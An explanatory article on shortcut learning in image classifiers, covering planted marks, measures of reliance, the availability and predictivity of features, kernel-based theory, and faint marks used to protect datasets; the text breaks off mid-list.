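# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and the detectability of injected marks

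## What is a shortcut, and why would researchers plant one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long chain of simple arithmetic to an image's pixel values to produce one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers collect labelled pictures and use an optimisation procedure to find values that reproduce the labels.

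In each training step, the network processes a batch of images, a loss function measures how far its scores are from the labels, and the optimiser shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody specifies what a dog is. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds, which receives images and labels but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird. The network can use anything in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether it is the shape of an ear, the lawn behind the animal or a photographer's stamp.

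### Shortcuts and same-source tests

A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task, so relying on it fails elsewhere. The *core feature* is the one that defines the task, such as the dog in a picture of a dog. *Reliance* is the extent to which a model's predictions depend on a feature. Some authors reserve "shortcut" for the model's behaviour, but it is useful to distinguish the feature from the behaviour because a shortcut can be present in the data without any model relying on it.

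*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy experiment to show how a network comes to rely on a shortcut. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training images (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and the labels gave no reason to prefer shape. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, adds to the problem. Once a simple feature yields the right labels with high confidence, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make the network learn other features.

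Developers normally test a classifier on images that they held back from training. They split one collection at random, so the held-back images contain the same shortcut at the same rate, and developers can't tell from a high score whether the classifier learned the shortcut or the intended rule. Delzer and Bender (2026) measured this effect in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They added a watermark to each of 1,000 photographs of faces, bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. Their network scored 94.0% on the 200 images they had held back, but 51.3%, about chance, on 19,400 further images in which bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes. Only four of the 200 held-back images had a watermark that didn't fit the pattern, so getting all four wrong would have lowered the score by two percentage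 points.

### A worked example

The watermark in that experiment is a *mark*: a shortcut that somebody adds to images on purpose. A mark can be a watermark, a tag, a patch, a blur, a tint or a faint pattern. Two settings describe how an experimenter applies it. *Opacity* is how strongly the mark blends into the image, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully covering). With opacity α, each affected pixel becomes

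new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × mark pixel

so a white mark (value 255) at opacity 0.1 lifts a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 141. *Prevalence* is the share of training images, usually of one class, that carry the mark.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of dogs and 1,000 of cats, with a mark on 800 of the dog images and 200 of the cat images. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "dog" when the mark is present and "cat" otherwise gets the 800 marked dogs and 800 unmarked cats right, for an accuracy of 80%. The same rule scores 50% if the mark is on 500 dogs and 500 cats, and 20% if it is on 200 dogs and 800 cats.

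Real networks rarely follow such a pure rule. One network might recognise the animal in the 70% of pictures where it is clear and use the mark in the rest, while another might ignore the mark and identify the animal correctly in 90% of pictures.

| Rule | Mark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Mark on half of each | Mark on 20% of dogs, 80% of cats | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
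| Animal if clear, otherwise mark | 94% | 85% | 76% | 85% |
| Animal only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mixed rule performs best on data from the original source but worse than the alternative on data from any other source. A developer who chooses the model with the best score on held-back data from the original source will therefore choose one that uses the mixed rule.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran almost this experiment, with 4,800 photographs of each animal and a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They report AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Their networks averaged 0.92 on test images from the same source as the training data, 0.79 when half of each class carried the watermark, and 0.86 with no watermarks. Networks trained on data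 with balanced watermarks scored about 0.89 on all three sets.

Clark and colleagues also trained networks on pictures without any watermark, and the performance of these networks fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.85 on the 80/20 set. A mark can evidently disturb a network that was not trained on it, so a fall in performance is good evidence of reliance only when compared with the result for a *reference model*, one trained in the same way without the fault.

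### Measuring reliance

Researchers commonly use three tests to expose reliance on a mark. The *clean* test uses images without the mark, the *marked* test pairs the mark with the same class as in training, and the *reversed* test pairs it with the wrong class. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) applied all three to chest X-rays. They gave each of five medical findings its own symbol and stamped symbols on about 90% of the training images, matching the true findings nine times out of ten. The table gives the average AUROC over the five findings.

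| Training images | Clean test | Marked test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Without symbols (reference) | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |

The network trained with symbols read clean X-rays as well as its reference model did, but a symbol almost completely overrode that ability whenever it was present. Testing the network only on clean images would not have revealed the shortcut.

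Reversing the link between a shortcut and a class gives the starkest figures. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), moving a patch of noise to the pneumonia class cut a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) broke the link instead. It stamped a watermark on every training image of the handwritten digit 6, then compared a test set marked the same way with one in which 20% of images, drawn from all ten digits, carried the watermark. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) varied the strength of the link, using pictures of clothing with a coloured patch, a telltale background or an overall tint. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on same-source images and fell on images with randomly assigned shortcuts, most steeply for the patch and the tint. This widening gap shows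 that the network used the shortcut.

Accuracy mixes the effect of the mark with the difficulty of the task. A more direct measure is the *spurious score*, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, introduced to certify the models in their study of auditors. Take unmarked images that the model does not already assign to the marked class, add the mark, and count how many move to that class:

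spurious score = (images that move to the marked class) ÷ (unmarked images not already assigned to it)

In symbols, for a model f, a mark m and a marked class j:

S(f, m, j) = P[ f(x with m) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

If a classifier labels 200 unmarked pictures as something other than "dog", and adding the mark changes 170 of those labels to "dog", the score is 170/200 = 0.85. The condition f(x) ≠ j excludes pictures that were already labelled "dog" without the mark, since the mark did not cause those predictions.

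Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score exceeded 0.85 and "normal" if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every mark they tested. The wide gap between the thresholds gives clear cases to test tools on, but it excludes models that rely moderately on a mark, which may well be the most common kind in practice.

### Why plant a mark

Suppose an inspection tool reports that an ordinary classifier recognises cows by the grass. We can check this only if we already know what the classifier uses, which is what the tool was supposed to tell us. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, conclude that direct evaluation on natural data is impossible for this reason. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, call the true explanation of a model on real-world data "fundamentally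 ill-defined", since it depends on whatever the network happened to learn. Human judgement is a poor substitute. In their example, every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If a tool correctly pointed to the cross, most users would think it was broken, because they expect it to point to the tumour.

Planting a mark gives researchers a known feature to check explanations against. They know what the mark is, where it sits and which images carry it, and they can produce any image with and without it. They still have to show that the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier set of dog and bird pictures in which the background predicted the animal perfectly. They found that a network trained on these pictures could classify well from the background alone or from the animal alone, so they could not assume that a correct explanation must point to the background.

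Their remedy is to weaken the link between the core feature and the label. For two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the mark according to the new labels. A classifier that ignores the mark can then expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, whether a picture shows a cat or a dog gives no information about its label, so a classifier that scores 95% on a large test set must be using the mark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, with marks that included watermarks, blurs and colour shifts, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. They also note that a network may rely on the *absence* of a mark ("no stamp, so cat"), so it is not a mistake for a tool to highlight the empty spot where a stamp would have been.

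This control makes the experiments less realistic. When labels are random, the animal in the image does not predict the label, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would rely on the mark or the animal if both were useful. Palepu and Beam concede that their symbols tracked the diagnosis more closely than a typical real artefact would, although they expect the findings to carry over to weaker links. Planted marks also tend to be simple. Delzer and Bender tested a more complex shortcut by using a person's gender to predict blond hair, with the same 98% link as for their watermark. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut was 72.7%, compared with 51.3% for the watermarked faces. The core features also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits their view that complex shortcuts are harder for a network to exploit.

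Results also do not always transfer between benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that best reduced reliance on shortcuts in one benchmark could do poorly on another. Failing a planted-mark experiment seems more informative than passing one, because a tool that misses a bold, perfectly predictive stamp has failed an easy case, while a tool that finds it may still miss the subtler shortcuts in ordinary data.

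### Three meanings of "detectable"

People call a mark "detectable" in three senses, and a mark can be detectable in one of them and not in another.

*Human visibility* is whether a person looking at the image would notice the mark. Adebayo and colleagues classify a text tag and a stripe pattern as visible, and a slight background blur as non-visible.

*Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how reliably that feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) points to theoretical work on what makes a model favour a shortcut. A feature's availability to a network can differ from its visibility to people. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut features made of fine, high-frequency patterns that people can barely see. In their stars and moons example, people can easily see where a shape sits, but a convolutional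 network could not have used location as a shortcut because it applies the same small filters at every position.

*Audit detectability* is whether inspecting the model reveals that it relies on the mark. Seeing a stamp in a photograph is not enough to show this, since the model may ignore the stamp. Whether an audit finds the reliance depends on the tool, what the auditor suspects and which images are available. Delzer and Bender note that explanations for individual images can look sound even when the model relies on a shortcut, because those images do not contain it.

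Auditors have several kinds of tools. An *attribution map*, or heat map, scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the prediction. Clustering methods, which *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) traces back to 2019, group many of these maps for a person to inspect. Concept tests measure how strongly a prediction responds to an idea the auditor defines beforehand, such as "stripes". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a given prediction. Counterfactual explainers make the smallest change to an image that flips the prediction. *Feature synthesis* generates images or patches that trigger a chosen class, without needing data that contain the trigger.

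## Why does a network use one feature rather than another?

Networks often rely on a feature that predicts the label less reliably than another feature in the same images, so a network trained on images where a mark and an animal both predict the label may not use the more reliable of the two. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating a feature's availability from its *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. The two are hard to change separately in photographs, so the researchers built artificial data in which they could set each independently.

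### Artificial data with two features

Each example has a class y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The researchers draw each number z_i from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean y × μ_i and variance 1. A larger μ_i therefore moves the two classes further apart. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so the predictivity ρ_i of feature i is the probability that the sign is right:

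ρ_i = P[ y = sign(z_i) ] = Φ(μ_i)

Here Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A predictivity of 0.90 requires μ ≈ 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ ≈ 1.04.

The network never receives z_s and z_c. It receives a list of 100 numbers, x, in which each feature lies along its own fixed random direction w_i of length 1:

x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c

The factor a_i is the *amplification* of feature i, the first of two ways to change the feature's availability. (Hermann and colleagues write it as α, the letter used above for opacity.) Doubling a_s spreads the inputs twice as far along the shortcut's direction without adding information about the label. In an image, repeating a feature across more pixels or increasing its contrast has this effect, so the size and opacity of a planted mark are natural counterparts of amplification.

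The second way is *nesting*, written η_i. Before adding the two features together, the researchers can pass one through η_i layers of a random nonlinear network. The scrambled feature contains the same information, but recovering it takes more computation.

### Shortcut bias

Some use of a shortcut can be statistically justified. In the main experiments, the two hidden numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, the best possible classifier for data from the same source gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. It reaches about 90.7% accuracy, compared with 90% from the core feature alone.

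Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with this optimum. They feed the network n = 900 probe points that evenly cover the combinations of z_s and z_c, including those where the features disagree. Let ŷ_j be 1 if the network assigns probe j to the positive class and 0 otherwise. Then

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ_j sign(z_s,j)| − |Σ ŷ_j sign(z_c,j)| )

where the sums run over all the probes. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The *shortcut bias* is the excess over the optimum:

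shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best possible classifier

The spurious score counts every prediction that changes when a mark is added, even though a model with no shortcut bias could also change some of its predictions.

### What increases the bias

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and was trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the network relied more on the one with the larger amplification. It relied on the shortcut even when the core feature was more predictive, provided the shortcut's amplification was large enough.

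The design of the network also affected the bias. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. It also depended on the activation function, a simple operation that the network applies between layers. Networks with ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or with tanh, a curved function, had a larger bias than otherwise identical networks with a linear activation. A single hidden layer was enough to produce this effect. In a separate experiment with equal amplification, networks relied more on a feature in plain form than on one nested under further layers.

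The same pattern appeared in simple pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square on each image and used the two hidden numbers to set their colours. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. When the colours were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle as its area increased. A circle with four times the area of the square dominated even when its colour was less predictive. The colours carried the same information at any size, so predictivity alone cannot explain the result.

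For more natural images, the researchers used Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where the bird and background agreed and fell on images where they disagreed. The gap between the two accuracies was much larger than it would be for a statistically optimal classifier. The result was similar for photographs of celebrities, where the label was "attractive" and the other feature was smiling.

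Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird. That step is somewhat circular, since here the only evidence of availability is the excess reliance that availability is supposed to explain. Their next experiment is more convincing because it changes the images in ways that *should* make the background less available:

- They enlarged the bird, which leaves fewer background pixels.
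- They cut out some of the squares surrounding the bird.
- They converted the background to greyscale.
- They blurred away its fine detail or covered it with noise.

Each change increased accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed, so the networks were using the bird more. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Enlarging the bird both makes it more available and shrinks the background, so that change alone doesn't separate the two effects. Removing the background's colour is the cleaner test because it leaves the bird untouched.

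### The kernel calculation

Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias mathematically, using the *neural tangent kernel*, a tool for studying very wide networks. As a network's layers become wider, training it increasingly resembles a simpler procedure that predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel k(x, x′) measures this similarity and depends on the network's architecture.

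For a given distribution of data, any kernel has a set of *eigenfunctions*, basic patterns of output that add up to the trained network's prediction. For a two-layer linear network, the kernel is the ordinary dot product, and under the paper's assumptions only one eigenfunction matters. For a two-layer ReLU network, two matter. One changes sign when the input does, like the linear one, and the other has the same value for x and −x.

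To find how much a prediction depends on a feature, the researchers multiply the feature's amplification by a factor b_i in the part of the formula that represents the class centres. They measure how closely the new prediction function matches the old one, ignoring overall scale. The sensitivity ζ_i is a derivative of this match with respect to b_i, at b_i = 1. If |ζ_1| is greater than |ζ_2|, the network relies more on feature 1.

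In the linear network, changing b_i only multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant. The shape of the prediction stays the same, so both sensitivities are zero whatever the amplifications are. This is the theorem that linear networks have no availability bias. In the ReLU network, changing b_i alters the proportions of the two eigenfunctions. The effect is very slight at first: the first eight derivatives are equal for the two features. The ninth differs, and from it the researchers obtain the direction of the bias:

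sign[ (a_1²μ_1² − a_2²μ_2²)(a_1 − a_2) ]

A value of +1 means the network is biased towards the more available feature, and −1 means it is biased towards the less available one. If the features are equally predictive (μ_1 = μ_2), the two brackets always have the same sign, so the bias is towards the more available feature.

Take a core feature with predictivity 0.90 (μ_c ≈ 1.28) and a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 (μ_s ≈ 1.04). Fix the core feature's amplification at 1 and vary the shortcut's:

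| Shortcut amplification a_s | a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c² | a_s − a_c | Sign | Feature favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.77 | −0.1 | + | Core (more available) |
| 1.1 | −0.34 | +0.1 | − | Core (less available) |
| 1.5 | +0.77 | +0.5 | + | Shortcut (more available) |

Under the formula, the network relies more on the feature with the larger product a × μ. It switches to the shortcut where a_s × 1.04 = a_c × 1.28, at an amplification ratio a_s/a_c of about 1.24. An amplification about a quarter larger is therefore enough to offset the shortcut's five-point deficit in predictivity.

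This threshold is a rough guide at best, because its derivation relies on several approximations. The derivation covers only two-layer networks in the limit of large width, replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic, and assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to their class centre. The researchers checked the last two approximations in simulations with 50 training examples and the true ReLU kernel, and the direction of the bias followed the same trend.

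The assumption of tight classes is harder to reconcile with the worked example. A predictivity of 0.90 means that one example in ten falls on the wrong side of the boundary. If the spread within each class shrinks towards zero while μ stays fixed, almost no examples fall on the wrong side, and both features become nearly perfect predictors. Using μ values for 0.90 and 0.85 therefore takes the formula beyond the case that the theorem covers. The depth experiment used these same predictivities, but its amplification ratio of 64 was about fifty times the predicted threshold. Its result agrees with the theory on the direction of the bias but does not show where the switch occurs. The theory also does not predict the size of the bias.

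### Earlier explanations

Researchers had already proposed several reasons why networks fail to use reliable features. The best known is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in several bands along the number line, the boundary needs a piece between each pair of neighbouring bands.

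In their image experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four image networks learned to classify these pictures perfectly, and all four used only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. The photographs were also learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks without the digits.

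In a second experiment, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the banded features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same kind of network learned the banded ones and scored 100%. The researchers also proved a version of the effect for networks with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later made the idea more rigorous with a general definition of a feature.

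Another explanation is that a network's state before training influences which feature it uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020, summarised by Hermann and colleagues) gave networks two equally predictive image features. The networks usually came to represent the feature that a linear classifier could read more easily from their untrained layers. An untrained network transforms its input at random, which preserves some features better than others.

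The third explanation is *gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. As mentioned earlier, when a network trains with cross-entropy loss, one feature can remove most of the error and leave little to drive the learning of others. They defined a feature's "strength" to determine which features dominate. Hermann and colleagues point out that this single quantity combines predictivity with availability, so it cannot show how one trades off against the other.

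These explanations overlap with the theory of availability, since a banded or nested feature is both less simple and less available. However, simplicity cannot explain the results of the amplification experiments, because both features in them have a linear relationship with the label. Similarly, shrinking a square tag does not change the complexity of the rule "tag present", so if a network then relies on the tag less, simplicity does not explain why.

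### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the same kernel framework but start from a different cause: most of the training images contain the shortcut. They treat the data as a set of clusters. On Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on water form a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λ_i, which sets how quickly the network learns that pattern:

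remaining error after time t = e^(−ηλ_i t) × initial error

where η is the learning rate. A pattern with a larger eigenvalue is learned sooner. Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network, eigenfunctions that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, which explains why networks learn shortcuts early.

Early learning would do little harm if the network later gave every feature its due. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculate the weight of each eigenfunction in the finished network. For clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, the results are

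λ_k = V + π_k m_k²

|w_k| = π_k m_k ÷ (V + π_k m_k²)

Here π_k is the share of the data in cluster k, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster contains 90% of the data and another 10%, with both centres at distance 1:

| Variance V | Learning speed λ, large cluster | Learning speed λ, small cluster | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
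|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

With tight clusters, the network learns the large cluster about eight times as fast as the small one but ends up giving them nearly equal weight. With spread-out clusters, the gap in speed is smaller, but the trained network gives the large cluster almost four times the weight of the small one. How fast a network learns a feature therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the trained network will depend on it.

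This result qualifies the theorem that linear networks are unbiased. Lim and colleagues call the assumption of small variance "somewhat risky" because real images scatter widely within each cluster. Their linear networks favour the larger cluster once the variance is substantial. The two results are compatible because one concerns how much a feature is amplified and the other how many images contain it. Together they suggest that a linear classifier could be sensitive to how many images carry a mark but not to how bold the mark is.

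Lim and colleagues then measure availability in trained networks. They take the labels that a feature would assign to the training images, written as a list g of +1s and −1s, and compare them with a table K of the kernel's similarity for every pair of images:

availability = gᵀKg ÷ ( ‖g‖² ‖K‖ )

The double bars denote overall size. A high score means that images with the same label under g are also similar under the kernel, so the network can learn g quickly.

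In one test, researchers added a small patch to the corner of handwritten digits, on 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of those from 5 to 9. The patch's measured availability increased with its size, from one pixel to seven by seven. This fits the finding about the circle and the square, and the patch is the kind of mark that researchers plant.

On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, the labels the network had in effect learned also had higher average availability than the true labels. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose those labels using the network's predictions, and because the average difference on Waterbirds under cross-entropy was only 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs.

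Measured availability also increased when the researchers made the shortcut agree more often with the true label, which makes availability harder to separate from predictivity. In the artificial data, amplification and predictivity are set independently. The kernel measure, however, is calculated from the training images and the labels the shortcut assigns to them, so changing how often a patch appears with each class changes both the clusters and the labels in the formula. A shortcut that matches the true label more closely will also share more of whatever makes that label easy to learn. It seems best to distinguish the properties of a mark that an experimenter can set independently of predictivity, such as its size, from how easily a particular network learns the mark from a particular dataset, which depends partly on predictivity.

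The availability score can also identify the wrong feature. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the Waterbirds images by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Since most of the images showed landbirds, the network first learned to predict "landbird" every time. Those predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the background, so the true labels received a higher availability score. But after training, the network's predictions followed the background most closely.

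### Where the explanations disagree

According to all these accounts, a network can rely on one feature even when it could learn a more predictive one. The accounts differ on what would prevent this.

Cross-entropy loss may make networks rely more on shortcuts, but it isn't necessary for shortcut learning. Training under cross-entropy keeps increasing the *margin*, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, and Puli and colleagues (2023) argued that this pressure leads linear networks to rely on shortcuts. To counter this, they penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network, as this penalty becomes very strong, the balance between features approaches the balance produced by squared-error loss. That balance still favours the larger clusters. They also found that ReLU networks trained with squared error rely on shortcuts, and Hermann and colleagues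 used squared error in their own experiments.

Researchers also disagree about whether the details of training matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, object that the standard kernel theory holds a network's internal features fixed, whereas real networks change them during training. They model training as a game in which each image is a player that pushes the network towards either the shortcut or the core feature. Images whose push reduces their own error gain influence over later updates. In this model, updates based on the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while updates based on small random batches favour the core feature. Consistent with this, smaller batches reduced the bias towards the shortcut in experiments with coloured digits.

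Shah and colleagues found no such benefit. They searched over batch size, learning rate and two other training settings, and kept the networks that scored best on held-out data. Even these networks relied entirely on the simple feature that was right 95% of the time, although using the other features could have given a score of 100%. The datasets were very different, so batch size may help with some shortcuts but not others. The game model also assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the shortcut and the core feature, which is a strong assumption if the network has never begun to learn the core feature.

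Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the images increased shortcut bias, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Their analysis suggests that noise across the whole image does the most damage to the weaker pattern, which is often the core feature. Let β be the strength of a feature's pattern in the table of similarities between training images, and σ the strength of the noise. In a large dataset, the squared overlap between the true pattern and the one that can be recovered from the noisy data approaches 1 − σ²/β² if β is greater than σ, and zero otherwise. With σ = 0.5, the squared overlap is 0.94 for a feature of strength 2, 0.31 for one of strength 0.6, and zero for one of strength 0.5 or less. When Hermann and colleagues added noise only to the background of Waterbirds images, shortcut bias fell because the noise weakened the shortcut.

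Pretraining also affects which feature a network uses. Lim and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs, in a dataset where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The version that started from random weights relied on the shortcut. The version pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. In the pretrained version, measured availability was also higher for the true labels than for the shortcut throughout training. This supports the older idea that the features a network can extract at the start of training affect which ones it goes on to use. It also means that the same mark, at the same size and prevalence, can be a strong shortcut for one network and a weak one for another.

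## Does a mark have to be visible for a network to learn it?

A network can learn a mark that people hardly notice. Marks that are easier for people to see are often easier for networks to learn too, and raising a mark's opacity has both effects. But this doesn't hold in several experiments, and in some of them a faint pattern harms a classifier more than a more conspicuous one.

### Fading a visible mark

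In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) studied marks as a way to protect data. The owner of a photo collection adds a different mark to the photos in each class. A network trained on these photos without permission then learns to recognise the marks and fails on unmarked ones.

One of their marks was a translucent number. Every class has an index, and each image in class 0, for example, receives a handwritten zero picked at random from a collection of digits. They applied the opacity formula given earlier, but only inside the digit:

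x′ = αM + (1 − α)Mx + (1 − M)x

where x is the old pixel value, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), α is the opacity, and M is 1 where the digit falls and 0 elsewhere. At opacity 0.5, a pixel of value 0.4 inside the digit becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Inside the digit, a pixel of value x rises by α(1 − x), where α is the opacity, so darker pixels change more. At opacity 0.5, a dark pixel of value 0.1 rises by 0.45, but a bright pixel of value 0.9 rises by only 0.05. The same mark at the same opacity can therefore be much more visible in one image than in another.

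Evtimov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on unmarked images. Without marks in the training images, the best network scored above 70%. With numbers overlaid on the training images at opacity 0.5, the best score was below 40%, and even the weakest opacity they tried reduced accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, the same opacity kept accuracy below 30%, compared with more than 50% for unmarked training data. These are the best scores from any point in training and, for CIFAR-10, across a range of learning rates and random starts, so they probably understate the damage to a typical unauthorised user.

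Low accuracy on unmarked images shows that the network failed to learn the objects well, but it doesn't directly show how well the network learned the mark. In *Rethinking Data Bias*, Jang, Han and colleagues measured that by showing networks the mark without the photograph. They paired each CIFAR-10 class with a type of clothing, such as aeroplanes with pullovers, and blended pictures of that clothing into half of the training photographs. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-18 networks.

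| Opacity | Unmarked photographs, no flips in training | Clothing alone, no flips in training | Clothing alone, random flips in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 83.5% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.4% | 86.9% | 76.6% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 86.1% |

When the researchers didn't flip the training images, more than doubling the mark's opacity raised accuracy on the clothing by less than six points, since the networks had already learned most of what they could at 0.3. When they randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically, the same increase added 17 points. Making the mark more opaque seems to compensate for the variation that flipping introduces.

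Accuracy on unmarked photographs barely fell, unlike in Evtimov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. This is probably because half of the training photographs here had no clothing in them, so the network still had to recognise aeroplanes and ships.

Opacity also affects networks that have finished training. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They covered the background, which the texture also filled in the original pictures, with white at six levels of opacity, from 0 (full texture) to 1 (no background texture). They then checked whether a network's internal representation of each picture was closer to its representation of a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture.

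With the full background texture, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels matched by shape in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it matched by shape slightly more often than by texture, and several other models matched by shape in 70–80% of trials. In every model, the preference for shape grew steadily as the background texture faded. Nobody had trained these networks to use the textures as class marks, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily a network learns a shortcut. It does suggest that fading a pattern weakens its influence on a comparison gradually, with no sharp threshold.

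### A few pixels

Evtimov and colleagues also tested a much smaller mark. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. For each class, they drew a random number for each of these values from a normal distribution with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.2, and selected the values whose number exceeded 0.5. This selected about 0.7% of the values, or 22 on average, which they then set to maximum brightness in every image of the class. The best network trained on these images scored no more than 40% on unmarked ones, so changing 0.7% of the values lowered accuracy about as much as adding the half-transparent number did.

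In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) placed a single pixel in each training image so that it indicated the class. Standard image networks learned to classify by that pixel.

People can struggle to learn such features even when they can see them. In the *Feature blindness* experiments, participants learned to sort objects by overall shape or colour, but struggled to use a conspicuous local feature that predicted the category well. In one experiment, the researchers pointed out the relevant feature (the location of a patch or the colour of a segment), and participants still could not learn to classify by it. They had trouble linking the feature to the category as well as noticing it. An auditor who judges a mark by how useful it would be to a person may therefore underestimate how useful it is to a network, even when the mark is plainly visible.

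### Marks that people hardly notice

Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, compared four marks that imitate errors in data collection:

- *Dust* covers a few pixels, like particles on a lens.
- *Hue* slightly changes the colour of the whole image, as different light might.
- *Lens* alters the image around its border.
- *Sensor* adds a low-intensity colour pattern, like that of a faulty camera sensor.

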